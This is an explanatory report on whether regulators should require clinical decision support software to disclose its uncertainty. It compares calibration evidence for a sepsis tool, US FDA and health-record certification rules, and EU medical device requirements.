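# Should regulators require clinical decision support software to disclose its uncertainty?

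## What it means for clinical software to disclose uncertainty

Clinical decision support software uses patient data to give a clinician information or recommendations about an individual patient's diagnosis, risk or treatment. For example, a program might read the record of a feverish patient in an emergency department and display "sepsis risk 12%". Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early antibiotics can improve the outcome, so the doctor has to decide quickly whether to start them. The doctor cannot tell from this figure whether the program had every blood test result it needed or estimated some of them, whether the developers' data included many similar patients or hardly any, how many patients given a 12% risk turned out to have sepsis, or whether a model built from another hospital's records would have put the same patient at 5% or 30%. Regulators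 could make manufacturers disclose some of this, but whether they should, and in what form, is disputed.

Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, comes close to the imagined product. It uses up to 22 measurements to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, and in April 2024 it became the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis to receive authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a consultancy's copy of the agency's decision summary, includes a sample screen. It shows a score of 92 out of 100, the band "very high", the measurements that raised or lowered the score, and a note that the albumin result was unavailable. The screen gives no interval around the 92, and the score is not a probability. According to the summary, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The doctor has to follow a link to find out how the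 developers built and tested the tool.

### Which software the question concerns

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, notes that the term "clinical decision support" can cover alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, ready-made order sets and diagnostic aids. Only some of this is legally a medical device. US law excludes certain software for health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Under the guidance, a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device enforcement, but the same program stays under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with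 marketing authorisation, and describes the health applications that FDA regulates as a subset of those in use. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using sepsis prediction tools that FDA had not reviewed when ImmunoScore arrived. A disclosure rule for medical devices would therefore miss some of the software that shows clinicians risk figures.

### The tool's average and the patient's result

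Suppose a developer tests a tool on 100 patients who have a disease, and the tool detects 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 90%. Another 100 patients would probably have given a slightly different share, and a standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 83% to 94%. This range reflects performance uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the software's average accuracy. A larger study reduces it, so if the tool detected 900 of 1,000 patients, the interval would be about 88% to 92%.

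The other quantity, output uncertainty, is how likely a particular output for a particular patient is to be wrong, or by how much. The interval around the average doesn't measure this, because it is the same for all 90 detections, which may include both obvious cases and cases the tool only just caught.

Models with similar average performance can give the same patient very different risks. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five models built from the same six facts about each of 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Average performance was measured by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a clot gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Three of the models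 scored 0.84. Yet for one patient those three gave risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%, on either side of the 2% cut-off, which the researchers had set low to miss few clots. Another patient got 37% from one of the three and 3% from a fourth model, whose area under the curve was 0.81. A hospital that compared only the average figures would have had little reason to prefer one model to another, and could not have known how much the choice would change these two patients' estimates.

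### A risk, and an interval around the risk

A predicted sepsis risk of 12% already expresses uncertainty. It means that about 12 of every 100 patients with the same recorded characteristics would have sepsis, and nobody knows whether this patient is one of them. An interval around the 12%, say from 6% to 21%, also expresses uncertainty about the model's estimate.

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a screen that shows both a risk estimate and an interval around it. The screen is from CRASH, an online calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, and gives an imaginary 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability by six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The 59% is the model's best estimate for a patient with these characteristics. The interval is there because the developers had only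 a sample of patients, and another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model and a different figure. Even if an enormous study narrowed the interval to between 58% and 60%, the family would still not know whether the patient would die or be severely disabled.

Statisticians disagree about whether to show the second layer. Some argue against it, and Riley and colleagues accept that in a consultation it may often be a needless complication, because a plain risk is hard enough to explain. They argue for an interval because its width can vary so much. Every value in the CRASH interval counts as a high risk. If the interval had run from 8% to 89%, the same 59% would have been close to worthless as a guide to treatment, but a screen showing only the 59% would have looked the same.

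### Where the uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy or overlapping data, where patients whose records look similar have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limits, above all from too little data or from patients unlike those in the data. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* has an example of each, from a model that estimates whether a person is sensitised to allergens. People with middling levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, get a probability of 0.443 because that group is a mixture of sensitised and unsensitised people. For people with low IgE and a very high eosinophil count, the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 36 participants.

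The amount of data used to develop a model affects how uncertain its predictions are. Riley and colleagues built two models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using the same method and candidate predictors but developing one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. The model developed from 500 patients put one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. It is a harder problem when the data include no patients of a certain kind, because an interval calculated from those data may not reflect the uncertainty about such patients. For instance, nobody evaluated ImmunoScore in patients under 18, and its decision summary lists this as a limitation.

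More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires changing what is measured. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer model that wrongly classified a 71-year-old man as positive, with an "overall uncertainty" of 0.916. His status as a smoker contributed most to that figure. An oncologist who reviewed the case said that a yes or no for smoking was not enough and that one had to know how much he smoked. Asking him might have reduced the uncertainty in a way that ten thousand more records with the same yes-or-no field could not. The 0.916 measures how poorly the program could reconstruct the patient's data from a compressed version, so a clinician who read it as "92% likely to be wrong" would be mistaken.

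### Calibration

A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. Of the cases given a 70% probability, about 70% should turn out positive. The same test applies to a confidence score, which is the software's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. If a program labels scans "no tumour" with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of those labels should be correct, but the score alone does not guarantee this.

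ImmunoScore's validation study allows a rough check of this kind. The table lists the tool's scores alongside how often patients with those scores had sepsis, as judged by a majority of three physicians.

| Band | Score | Patients | With sepsis | Observed frequency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | 232 | 7 | 3.0% (1.2% to 6.1%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 | 12.7% (8.0% to 19.0%) |
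| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 | 36.6% (30.9% to 42.6%) |
| Very high | 87.2 to 100 | 33 | 23 | 69.7% (51.3% to 84.4%) |

Sepsis becomes more common with each higher score band. But the warning against reading the scores as percentages is well founded, because only about 70% of patients with scores of 87 and above had sepsis. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, explains that the developers had adjusted the scores to match the probability of sepsis. However, they did this on patients of whom 32% had sepsis by an automated reading of the records. In the validation hospitals, physicians judged the cases, and the rate was 22%. Either difference could have made the scores less accurate as probabilities. More generally, a tool calibrated in one population can be miscalibrated in another. The intervals in the last column express performance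 uncertainty, so a patient with a score of 13 has the same interval, 8% to 19%, as a patient with a score of 30.

Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. Software that gave every patient in that study a risk of 22% would have been perfectly calibrated overall but could not have distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones. An interval also does not correct a badly calibrated estimate. Riley and colleagues show a model of breast cancer recurrence in which patients with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk somewhere between about 25% and 45%. A narrow interval around that 20%, calculated from the development data, would have made the wrong figure look reliable.

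### What clinicians do with an output

The practical reason to disclose uncertainty is to change how clinicians use the software. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. The FDA guidance distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. According to the guidance, the bias grows when time is short. In its order on ImmunoScore, FDA (2024) listed over-reliance among the health risks that the manufacturer must control.

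Disclosing uncertainty would help if it made clinicians more sceptical of the software's wrong outputs than of its right ones. If it made them equally sceptical of every output, they would just rely on the software too little instead of too much. With a disease like sepsis, this could delay antibiotics for patients whom the software had correctly identified.

### Three forms that a requirement could take

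Disclosure in the labelling appears in the instructions, a model card (a short standard summary of how developers built and tested a model) or a public summary, away from the screen that shows the result. It suits performance uncertainty, which is the same for every patient. People who choose software for a hospital are the most likely to read it, while a doctor on a night shift may never open it.

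Software can disclose uncertainty beside each result, as a confidence score, an interval, a set of possible answers or a verbal qualifier such as "low confidence". CRASH does this with its interval. This is the direct way to inform a clinician about output uncertainty. It is also the most demanding, because the software has to estimate its own uncertainty for each patient and the clinician has to interpret the estimate correctly, perhaps in seconds.

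In selective prediction, the software withholds its output when its estimated uncertainty passes a set limit, so clinicians do not have to interpret the uncertainty themselves. ImmunoScore does something similar when it shows a "No Result" screen if any of 12 required measurements is still missing after three and a half hours, but that rule responds to missing data rather than to an estimate of uncertainty. If any of the other ten measurements is missing, the software fills in a value and shows a score as usual. True selective prediction would require someone to set the uncertainty limit, and it would leave clinicians without the software's help in the most uncertain cases, which may be the ones where they most want it.

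The right answer may depend on the form of disclosure. Evidence that doctors misread intervals on a busy screen would be a reason to leave the intervals off the screen, but not out of the instructions. Similarly, Riley and colleagues want every prediction model to indicate its uncertainty, for the benefit of those who appraise and choose models as well as those who use them, but they do not recommend that doctors pass it on to patients by default.

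The question is which of these forms of disclosure, if any, regulators should require, and for which software. Rules in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere set out what manufacturers must already disclose. Medical laboratories offer an imperfect precedent, because the reference interval on a laboratory report describes the spread among healthy people, not the error of the test. Technical studies test whether software can estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Decision theory shows when such an estimate should change what a clinician does, and experiments on clinicians test whether it does. Marketed products, surveys and responses to public consultations show what manufacturers disclose voluntarily and what clinicians and patients want. Requiring manufacturers to publish performance figures in the labelling needs much less evidence than requiring software to show an uncertainty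 figure with each output. A figure shown with each output would be useless or harmful if it were inaccurate, irrelevant to decisions, or misused or ignored by clinicians.

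## What United States rules ask for

No federal rule requires all clinical decision support software to show how uncertain each output is. Congress exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. For software that remains a device, FDA can impose binding conditions on a whole type of product, and it recommends further disclosures in non-binding guidance. Separate rules for electronic health record systems cover predictive tools whether or not they are devices. Most of these provisions concern disclosure in the labelling. When FDA seeks information about output uncertainty, it is mainly for its own reviewers.

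### The conditions for exemption from device regulation

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. It must work with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as practice guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

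These criteria are binding law, but they set the terms of an exemption and do not impose a duty to disclose. A developer who prefers not to explain a program can still seek to market it as a device. If a program meets all four criteria, its developer does not have to submit it to FDA, so the developer is the first to judge whether the explanation is good enough. Any disclosure goes to the clinician. Under the Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can still return exempt software to device regulation by a final order, after notice and a comment period, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

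Much medical AI counts as a device however well it explains its recommendations. Software that analyses scans, tissue slides or ECG traces is a device because of its inputs, and so is decision support for patients or their carers. FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Its examples include software that analyses a patient's information to detect stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm. The sepsis program in the emergency department would therefore be a device even if it disclosed its uncertainty perfectly.

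### What the clinician has to be able to review

The Act does not specify what an independent review requires. FDA published its interpretation in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. FDA lists the 2026 version as final, but even final guidance is not binding, so a developer may enable the review by means other than those FDA describes.

The core recommendations are the same in both versions. FDA recommends that the developer state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients, list the data the product needs, and describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. All of this can go in the labelling. FDA also recommends that the output for each patient give the clinician relevant information about that patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

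FDA's recommendation on testing comes close to asking developers to disclose performance uncertainty. It recommends describing the results of clinical studies so that professionals can judge the software's likely performance and limits in their own patients, including any groups in which it is untested or its performance varies widely. But FDA does not ask for confidence intervals, so a developer could report a sensitivity of 90% without one and still follow the recommendation as written. One of FDA's examples goes a little further. For a program that ranks cancer drugs according to published studies, the clinician would get a brief summary of each study's strength, including the number of patients.

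The part about the output covers the causes of uncertainty but not its size. In one of FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, a program uses the daily step counts of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up, and shows how many days lack data or whether the counts vary widely. ImmunoScore's note that the albumin result was unavailable is a similar disclosure. It tells the doctor that a result is missing, but not whether that result could have moved the score by 2 points or by 40.

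Neither version mentions confidence intervals, confidence scores or calibration. The same omission appears in FDA's examples of software that fails the independent-review criterion. One is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the clinician cannot find out which information it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. FDA does not object that the program gives no indication of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong, so a program could fix every listed fault and still not disclose its uncertainty.

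FDA asks for less detail in its 2026 revision. In 2022 it wanted background information on the inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, the datasets and the validation. It now accepts a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and says that the summary "could" include the logic or methods. To avoid information overload, it also advises putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available. Supporters of disclosing uncertainty can cite this advice to argue that a confidence figure is decision-relevant enough to come first, while opponents can argue that clinicians cannot use the figure and that it belongs in the further detail.

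FDA's concern about automation bias underlies much of this guidance, but the evidence it cites is thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary on the revision, points out that FDA still cites only one article for the concern, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The concern may still be right, and there are more recent experiments on clinicians, but the evidence in the guidance gives FDA little basis for deciding which disclosures would reduce the bias.

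### Whether a risk figure makes software a device

In 2022 FDA treated a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, not as support for a recommendation. Software that produced one therefore failed the criterion about recommendations and could not be exempt from device regulation. Software that only flagged that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease failed for the same reason. FDA thought clinicians were more likely to accept a single output without considering other information than to accept one item from a list. Software that produced a ranked list of options could still be exempt.

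FDA's 2022 interpretation gave developers a reason to leave numbers out. Suppose a program reviews the record of a patient with a long-standing cough and estimates a 60% probability of asthma, 25% of acid reflux and 15% of something else. If it met the other criteria, it could list asthma and then reflux without counting as a device, but printing the percentages would have made it one. The clinician would learn more from the percentages, because the list would be the same if the estimates were 36%, 34% and 30%. A developer could therefore avoid FDA review by removing the percentages. This incentive follows from the wording of the guidance, and is not evidence that developers acted on it.

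Industry lawyers criticized the interpretation on other grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the Act requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and that FDA's extra conditions were inconsistent with the text. According to the National Law Review, FDA rejected a petition on the subject in January 2025 and defended its 2022 position, then loosened parts of that position a year later.

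The 2026 text no longer contains the sentence about risk probabilities and scores. FDA still interprets the Act as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion). That condition suits a treatment recommendation better than a risk figure, since a 12% risk is not an option a clinician could choose, but FDA's examples include several risk predictions, so the policy covers them too. The table compares the two versions for software that meets the other criteria, except where its urgency rules it out. Where the 2022 version had no matching example, its column applies FDA's general interpretation.

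| What the software gives the clinician | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Exempt | Exempt |
| One named antibiotic, chosen from symptoms and history | Device | No enforcement intended |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from routine data | Device | No enforcement intended |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Device | No enforcement intended |
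| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Alarm for possible sepsis | Device | Device |

A risk figure therefore no longer brings software under active oversight by itself. Cooley reads the change the same way, but adds that FDA has not permitted risk scoring in every case. A developer whose product resembles one of the examples can be fairly confident about showing a probability. Other developers have less guidance, especially if FDA might consider the decision their software supports urgent. For instance, software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements remains a device. Developers of software that supports urgent decisions or reads images also no longer have an incentive to leave out the probability, because doing so would not exempt the software.

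The new position is also easy to reverse. Enforcement discretion does not change the law or the software's legal status, and FDA could withdraw it by revising the guidance again. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA issued the 2026 revision without seeking public comment, which it calls unusual for changes of this size. A developer who adds probabilities to the screen today has no guarantee that doing so won't affect the product's regulatory status later. Even so, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

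One of the new examples is a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and that may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". To do this, the program needs some estimate of how probable the alternatives are. FDA does not set a threshold for "highly improbable" or ask developers to display the estimate, so a clinician who sees one diagnosis cannot tell whether the developers dropped alternatives below 1% or below 10%.

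If FDA required device software to display uncertainty with each output, it would have to decide whether to apply the rule to products for which it has suspended enforcement. The rule would also add to the regulatory burden on device software. Developers whose products are close to the boundary between device and non-device software would then have another reason to keep them outside the device category, perhaps by replacing estimates with ranked lists.

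### What FDA recommends for AI-enabled devices

The most detailed federal text on the subject is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, and FDA had listed it as a priority to complete in fiscal 2027. Even the final version would not be binding, since "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. It could still influence manufacturers, because it describes what they should include in applications to market a device, and FDA may ask for more information while reviewing one.

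FDA's draft clearly recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. It also recommends that manufacturers evaluate performance in subgroups of the intended patients, where intervals are most informative. For example, a tool might detect 90% of cases overall and 18 of the 20 cases among patients over 80. Both rates are 90%, but the interval for the older patients runs from about 70% to 97%. A hospital that treats mainly older patients would have reason to ask for more data before buying the tool.

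Even a correct interval has limits. In the draft, FDA warns of data drift, in which the systems that supply a device's inputs change over time and affect its performance in ways that users may not notice. If a hospital replaces a laboratory analyser, for example, an interval from the original study does not account for the new one.

The draft describes information about output uncertainty as useful to FDA's reviewers. A manufacturer could give FDA a careful analysis of how the device's uncertainty varies between patients, receive authorisation, and sell a product that shows clinicians none of it. Such an analysis may still protect patients, because reviewers could restrict the device's use or ask for a design change, but it does not help a doctor tell a reliable output from an unreliable one.

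In the draft, FDA also suggests that the public summary accompanying an authorised device describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions". The phrase is ambiguous. A confidence level is usually the 95% in "95% confidence interval", so a manufacturer might satisfy the recommendation by naming that percentage. But "of predictions" suggests something more, such as how confident the device is in individual outputs and whether that confidence is justified. On either reading, the disclosure is in the labelling, so it cannot give the score for a particular patient. FDA also offers a model card as an optional format for device information.

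The draft allows manufacturers to disclose uncertainty with each output but does not recommend a confidence figure for every device. It treats the screen, alerts, labelling and training as parts of one user interface, and suggests that manufacturers place important information where users will have it at the right time. Manufacturers may communicate risks through on-screen information or alerts. If users can change alert thresholds or switch elements such as quality indicators or heatmaps on and off, FDA wants manufacturers to explain in their application who can make the change and how it might affect decisions. FDA could then consider in advance, for example, the possibility that a hospital administrator might hide an optional confidence display from every doctor there.

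Two warnings in the draft count against simply requiring software to display a number. First, transparency alone may not control a risk, so a manufacturer worried about over-reliance could not assume that a confidence score would prevent it. Second, poorly designed visualisations can mislead. Both warnings fit FDA's definition of transparency, under which information must be accessible and also "functionally comprehensible". A score that clinicians see but misread would fail that test, as ImmunoScore's would if doctors took it for a percentage risk. The draft also cautions that quality filters may discard hard cases, which matters for software that withholds outputs.

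### Binding rules for particular types of device

FDA can also require disclosure through special controls, which are conditions that manufacturers must meet to market a given type of moderate-risk device. FDA sets them by regulation in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and many specify what the labelling must contain.

Section 892.2080, the rule for radiological triage software, explicitly requires disclosure of performance uncertainty, which is not required for decision support software in general. Triage software looks for signs of urgent disease in scans and notifies a specialist or moves the patient up the queue. Its labelling must summarise the performance testing and give the results with their statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. It must also describe situations in which the software may fail or perform below its expected level, such as when image quality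 is poor.

Section 892.2060 covers software that helps to judge whether a lesion on a scan is suspicious for cancer. Its labelling must likewise describe the situations in which the software may fail. The manufacturer must summarise the test methods, dataset and results, with separate analyses for factors such as lesion characteristics and imaging equipment. But the section does not expressly mention statistical uncertainty. The difference is hard to justify clinically, since a radiologist has as much reason to know how precisely a cancer tool's accuracy was measured as a triage tool's.

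Section 870.2210, which covers software that predicts cardiovascular events from vital signs, requires other information that bears on uncertainty. The labelling must include the key assumptions behind the calculation, the expected performance for all intended patients and conditions, and guidance on interpreting the output. It must also give a specific time or a range of times before the predicted event occurs. From a range of 5 to 15 minutes, an anaesthetist could tell how uncertain the timing of a predicted fall in blood pressure is, but not how likely the fall is. The manufacturer must give FDA the device's sensitivity and specificity as percentages and as numbers, so a reviewer could calculate an interval. The manufacturer must also assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output.

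None of these three sections requires a confidence score or an interval beside each result, but they show that FDA can make disclosure binding without a new Act of Congress. The agency could add a requirement for statistical uncertainty to the special controls for other types of device, as it did for triage software. It would have to do so one type at a time, and so far the requirements are uneven across types.

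### The discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, complicates disclosure because its answers can sound certain without containing any number. In August 2026, FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper for outside parties, who had until 19 October to respond. The paper is not binding, and FDA's accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, does not propose a policy change, and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

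Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the main idea is to evaluate a device somewhat as the medical profession evaluates doctors. Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks covering up to ten areas of competence, depending on its use and risk. They would then confirm its performance in more realistic clinical conditions. One area covers calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral (handing a question over to a clinician when appropriate). False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.

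This would regulate uncertainty by testing for it. FDA would receive the results before the device reached the market, and the summary does not describe any requirement to show clinicians a figure. But a device could hardly pass such a test unless it qualified its answers suitably, so clinicians would probably see the effect. A developer also could not pass the benchmarks as a whole by making the device defer on everything, because excessive refusal counts as a failure in another area of competence. The approach prescribes no format, which may suit software that produces paragraphs. Its weakness is that a device might express doubt appropriately on benchmark questions but not in a long conversation about an unusual patient.

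Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency's digital health advisory committee considered generative AI products in November 2024. The committee suggested that developers give FDA their hallucination rates, which measure how often the software makes things up, and estimates of the uncertainty of its output. As in the 2025 draft, this information would go to the regulator.

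The discussion paper also places a cardiovascular risk score at the least directive end of its scale of device activity, below a recommendation to seek emergency care. The scale grades risk and does not determine whether software is a device, but this placement still differs from FDA's view in 2022, when it grouped a risk score with specific outputs that might replace a clinician's judgement. On the newer view, giving clinicians a probability leaves more of the decision to them than telling them what to do.

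A more prominent passage uses "uncertainty" to mean FDA's uncertainty about a device rather than the device's uncertainty about a patient. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after it goes on sale. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to manufacturers and has advocated this trade since 2024, argues that monitoring catches failures that no study before launch could predict. That may be true, but if manufacturers ran smaller studies before launch, their early performance figures would have wider confidence intervals, and the first hospitals to use a device would have more need to see them.

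### Predictive tools in certified health records

Clinicians see many predictions through electronic health record systems, which have a separate set of rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, a federal agency that oversees the certification of these systems, published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to satisfy some Medicare programmes, so the rule applies to the main vendors. It covers predictive tools that a vendor supplies as part of its certified system, whether or not FDA regards them as devices.

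From January 2025, HTI-1 required vendors to provide 31 "source attributes" for each such tool. These are plain-language facts about how the tool was made and tested, similar to those in a model card. They include the intended patients and users, known risks and limitations, the data behind the model, the steps taken to make it fair, and measures of its validity in test data. For some attributes, including validity in data from outside the original source, the system may indicate that the information is not available, so a hospital may get no figure for patients like its own.

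HTI-1 requires vendors who want certification to disclose information in the labelling. The hospital identifies the users who receive it, and they need not include the doctor at the bedside. The rule does not specify confidence intervals around the measures of validity, and none of the attributes it lists is a confidence score or interval for an individual patient. Its advantage over device regulation is that it can cover software FDA has never reviewed, such as a sepsis model supplied by a health record vendor.

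In December 2025 the same office proposed HTI-5, which would remove the source attribute requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden of certification. The requirements remain binding unless a final rule removes them. Without them, a hospital that received an exempt predictive tool with its record system would have to rely largely on its own tests, on contract terms, or on what the vendor chose to disclose to keep the exemption.

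## What European Union rules ask for

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a medical device there, however well it explains its recommendations, and its manufacturer must tell users about its accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is due to add further duties for most clinical AI from August 2028. Neither the device rules nor the AI Act expressly requires a confidence interval around a performance figure or a confidence score beside a result, but a regulator could interpret general duties in both as requiring one or the other.

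### How the device rules classify software

The main law is the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes also starts in class IIa, and all other software is in class I.

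If a sepsis score is wrongly low, a doctor may withhold antibiotics and the patient may die. Rule 11, read literally, therefore puts the score in class III. A manufacturer might argue for a lower class because the doctor also examines the patient and sees the test results, but it could hardly argue for class I.

A device's class affects disclosure indirectly. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale, so the manufacturer is not the only judge of its own accuracy claims. In classes IIa and IIb, however, the notified body may examine the technical documentation of only a sample of the manufacturer's devices. A notified body's involvement also brings an AI device under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

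### Limits of accuracy

The Regulation's *Annex I General Safety and Performance Requirements* (2017) applies to devices of every class. Section 15 comes closest to a duty to disclose uncertainty. It requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer to indicate "the limits of accuracy".

This works well for a thermometer. If the instructions give its accuracy as plus or minus 0.1°C, a nurse who reads 38.4°C knows the true temperature is probably between 38.3°C and 38.5°C. One line in the labelling is enough because roughly the same error applies to every reading. The error of a risk estimate can vary much more between patients. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues developed from 500 patients put one patient's risk between 8% and 58%. No single limit in the instructions could describe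 both that patient and one with a narrow interval.

The Regulation does not define a measuring function, so it is debatable whether a sepsis score has one. The score is a number calculated from other numbers, and doctors may act on it much as they would on a temperature. The better view, though, is that it only interprets what the laboratory's analyser has measured. A measurement normally gives the size of something present in the patient, such as the concentration of lactate in the blood, but there is no true value in the patient to compare with a sepsis risk of 12%. Section 15 also requires measurements to be in legal units, which makes sense for degrees or millimoles but not for a probability.

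A sepsis score isn't exempt for that reason, because Section 15 also covers diagnostic devices. A tool that helps a doctor decide whether a patient has sepsis is diagnostic in the ordinary sense of the word. A tool that predicts a heart attack within ten years is a harder case, because the Regulation's definition of a medical device lists prediction and prognosis separately from diagnosis. The manufacturer could argue that its tool neither diagnoses nor measures, and so need not state any limits of accuracy. That would be odd, since a ten-year forecast is hardly more certain than a diagnosis.

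Even where the duty clearly applies, Section 15 does not define a risk score's limits of accuracy or specify where the manufacturer must indicate them. The limits could be confidence intervals around sensitivity and specificity, a table comparing predicted with observed risks, or a description of the patients for whom the accuracy figures hold. A manufacturer that printed only "sensitivity 90%" would have stated the tool's accuracy but arguably not its limits. A confidence interval would be a natural way to state them. The requirement to indicate limits is therefore the best argument in the device rules for a duty to disclose performance uncertainty, although the text never mentions confidence intervals.

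### Repeatability and instructions for use

Section 17 requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatable software gives the same result whenever it receives the same data, but that result can still be wrong. The five models for deep vein thrombosis that Yusufujiang and colleagues compared could each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree about the same patient. Repeatability is harder to achieve with generative AI, which may give different answers to the same question. Section 17 also requires developers of software for mobile devices to take into account the size and contrast of the screen, and a phone's screen limits how much an app can usefully show beside a result.

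Section 23 requires the instructions for use to state the intended patients and users, the device's performance characteristics, and any residual risks, meaning those that remain despite the manufacturer's built-in safeguards. If the device has a measuring function, the instructions must also give its claimed accuracy. They must use terms that the intended user readily understands, so a manufacturer that included a confidence interval might have to explain it. Like FDA's recommendations for exempt software, Section 23 lets a manufacturer report an average without its uncertainty.

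Under Section 23, manufacturers may put safety and performance information on the device itself, on the packaging or in the instructions. A manufacturer with a website must also publish the information there and keep it up to date. Manufacturers could therefore show an accuracy statement on the screen, but they do not have to. Devices in classes I and IIa may come without instructions if people can use them safely without any.

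### Software that interprets laboratory results

A separate law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, covers tests on samples such as blood, along with software whose results depend mainly on such tests. A program that interprets a panel of blood markers would usually fall under this law. A sepsis score that combines blood results with temperature, pulse and blood pressure could fall under either regulation, depending on which data contribute most to its purpose.

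The *Annex I General Safety and Performance Requirements* of this second regulation is more specific about performance. Where applicable, a device must achieve the analytical performance its manufacturer states, including precision and limits of detection. It must also achieve the stated clinical performance, which covers sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios, and positive and negative predictive values. The instructions for use must give the analytical and clinical performance characteristics.

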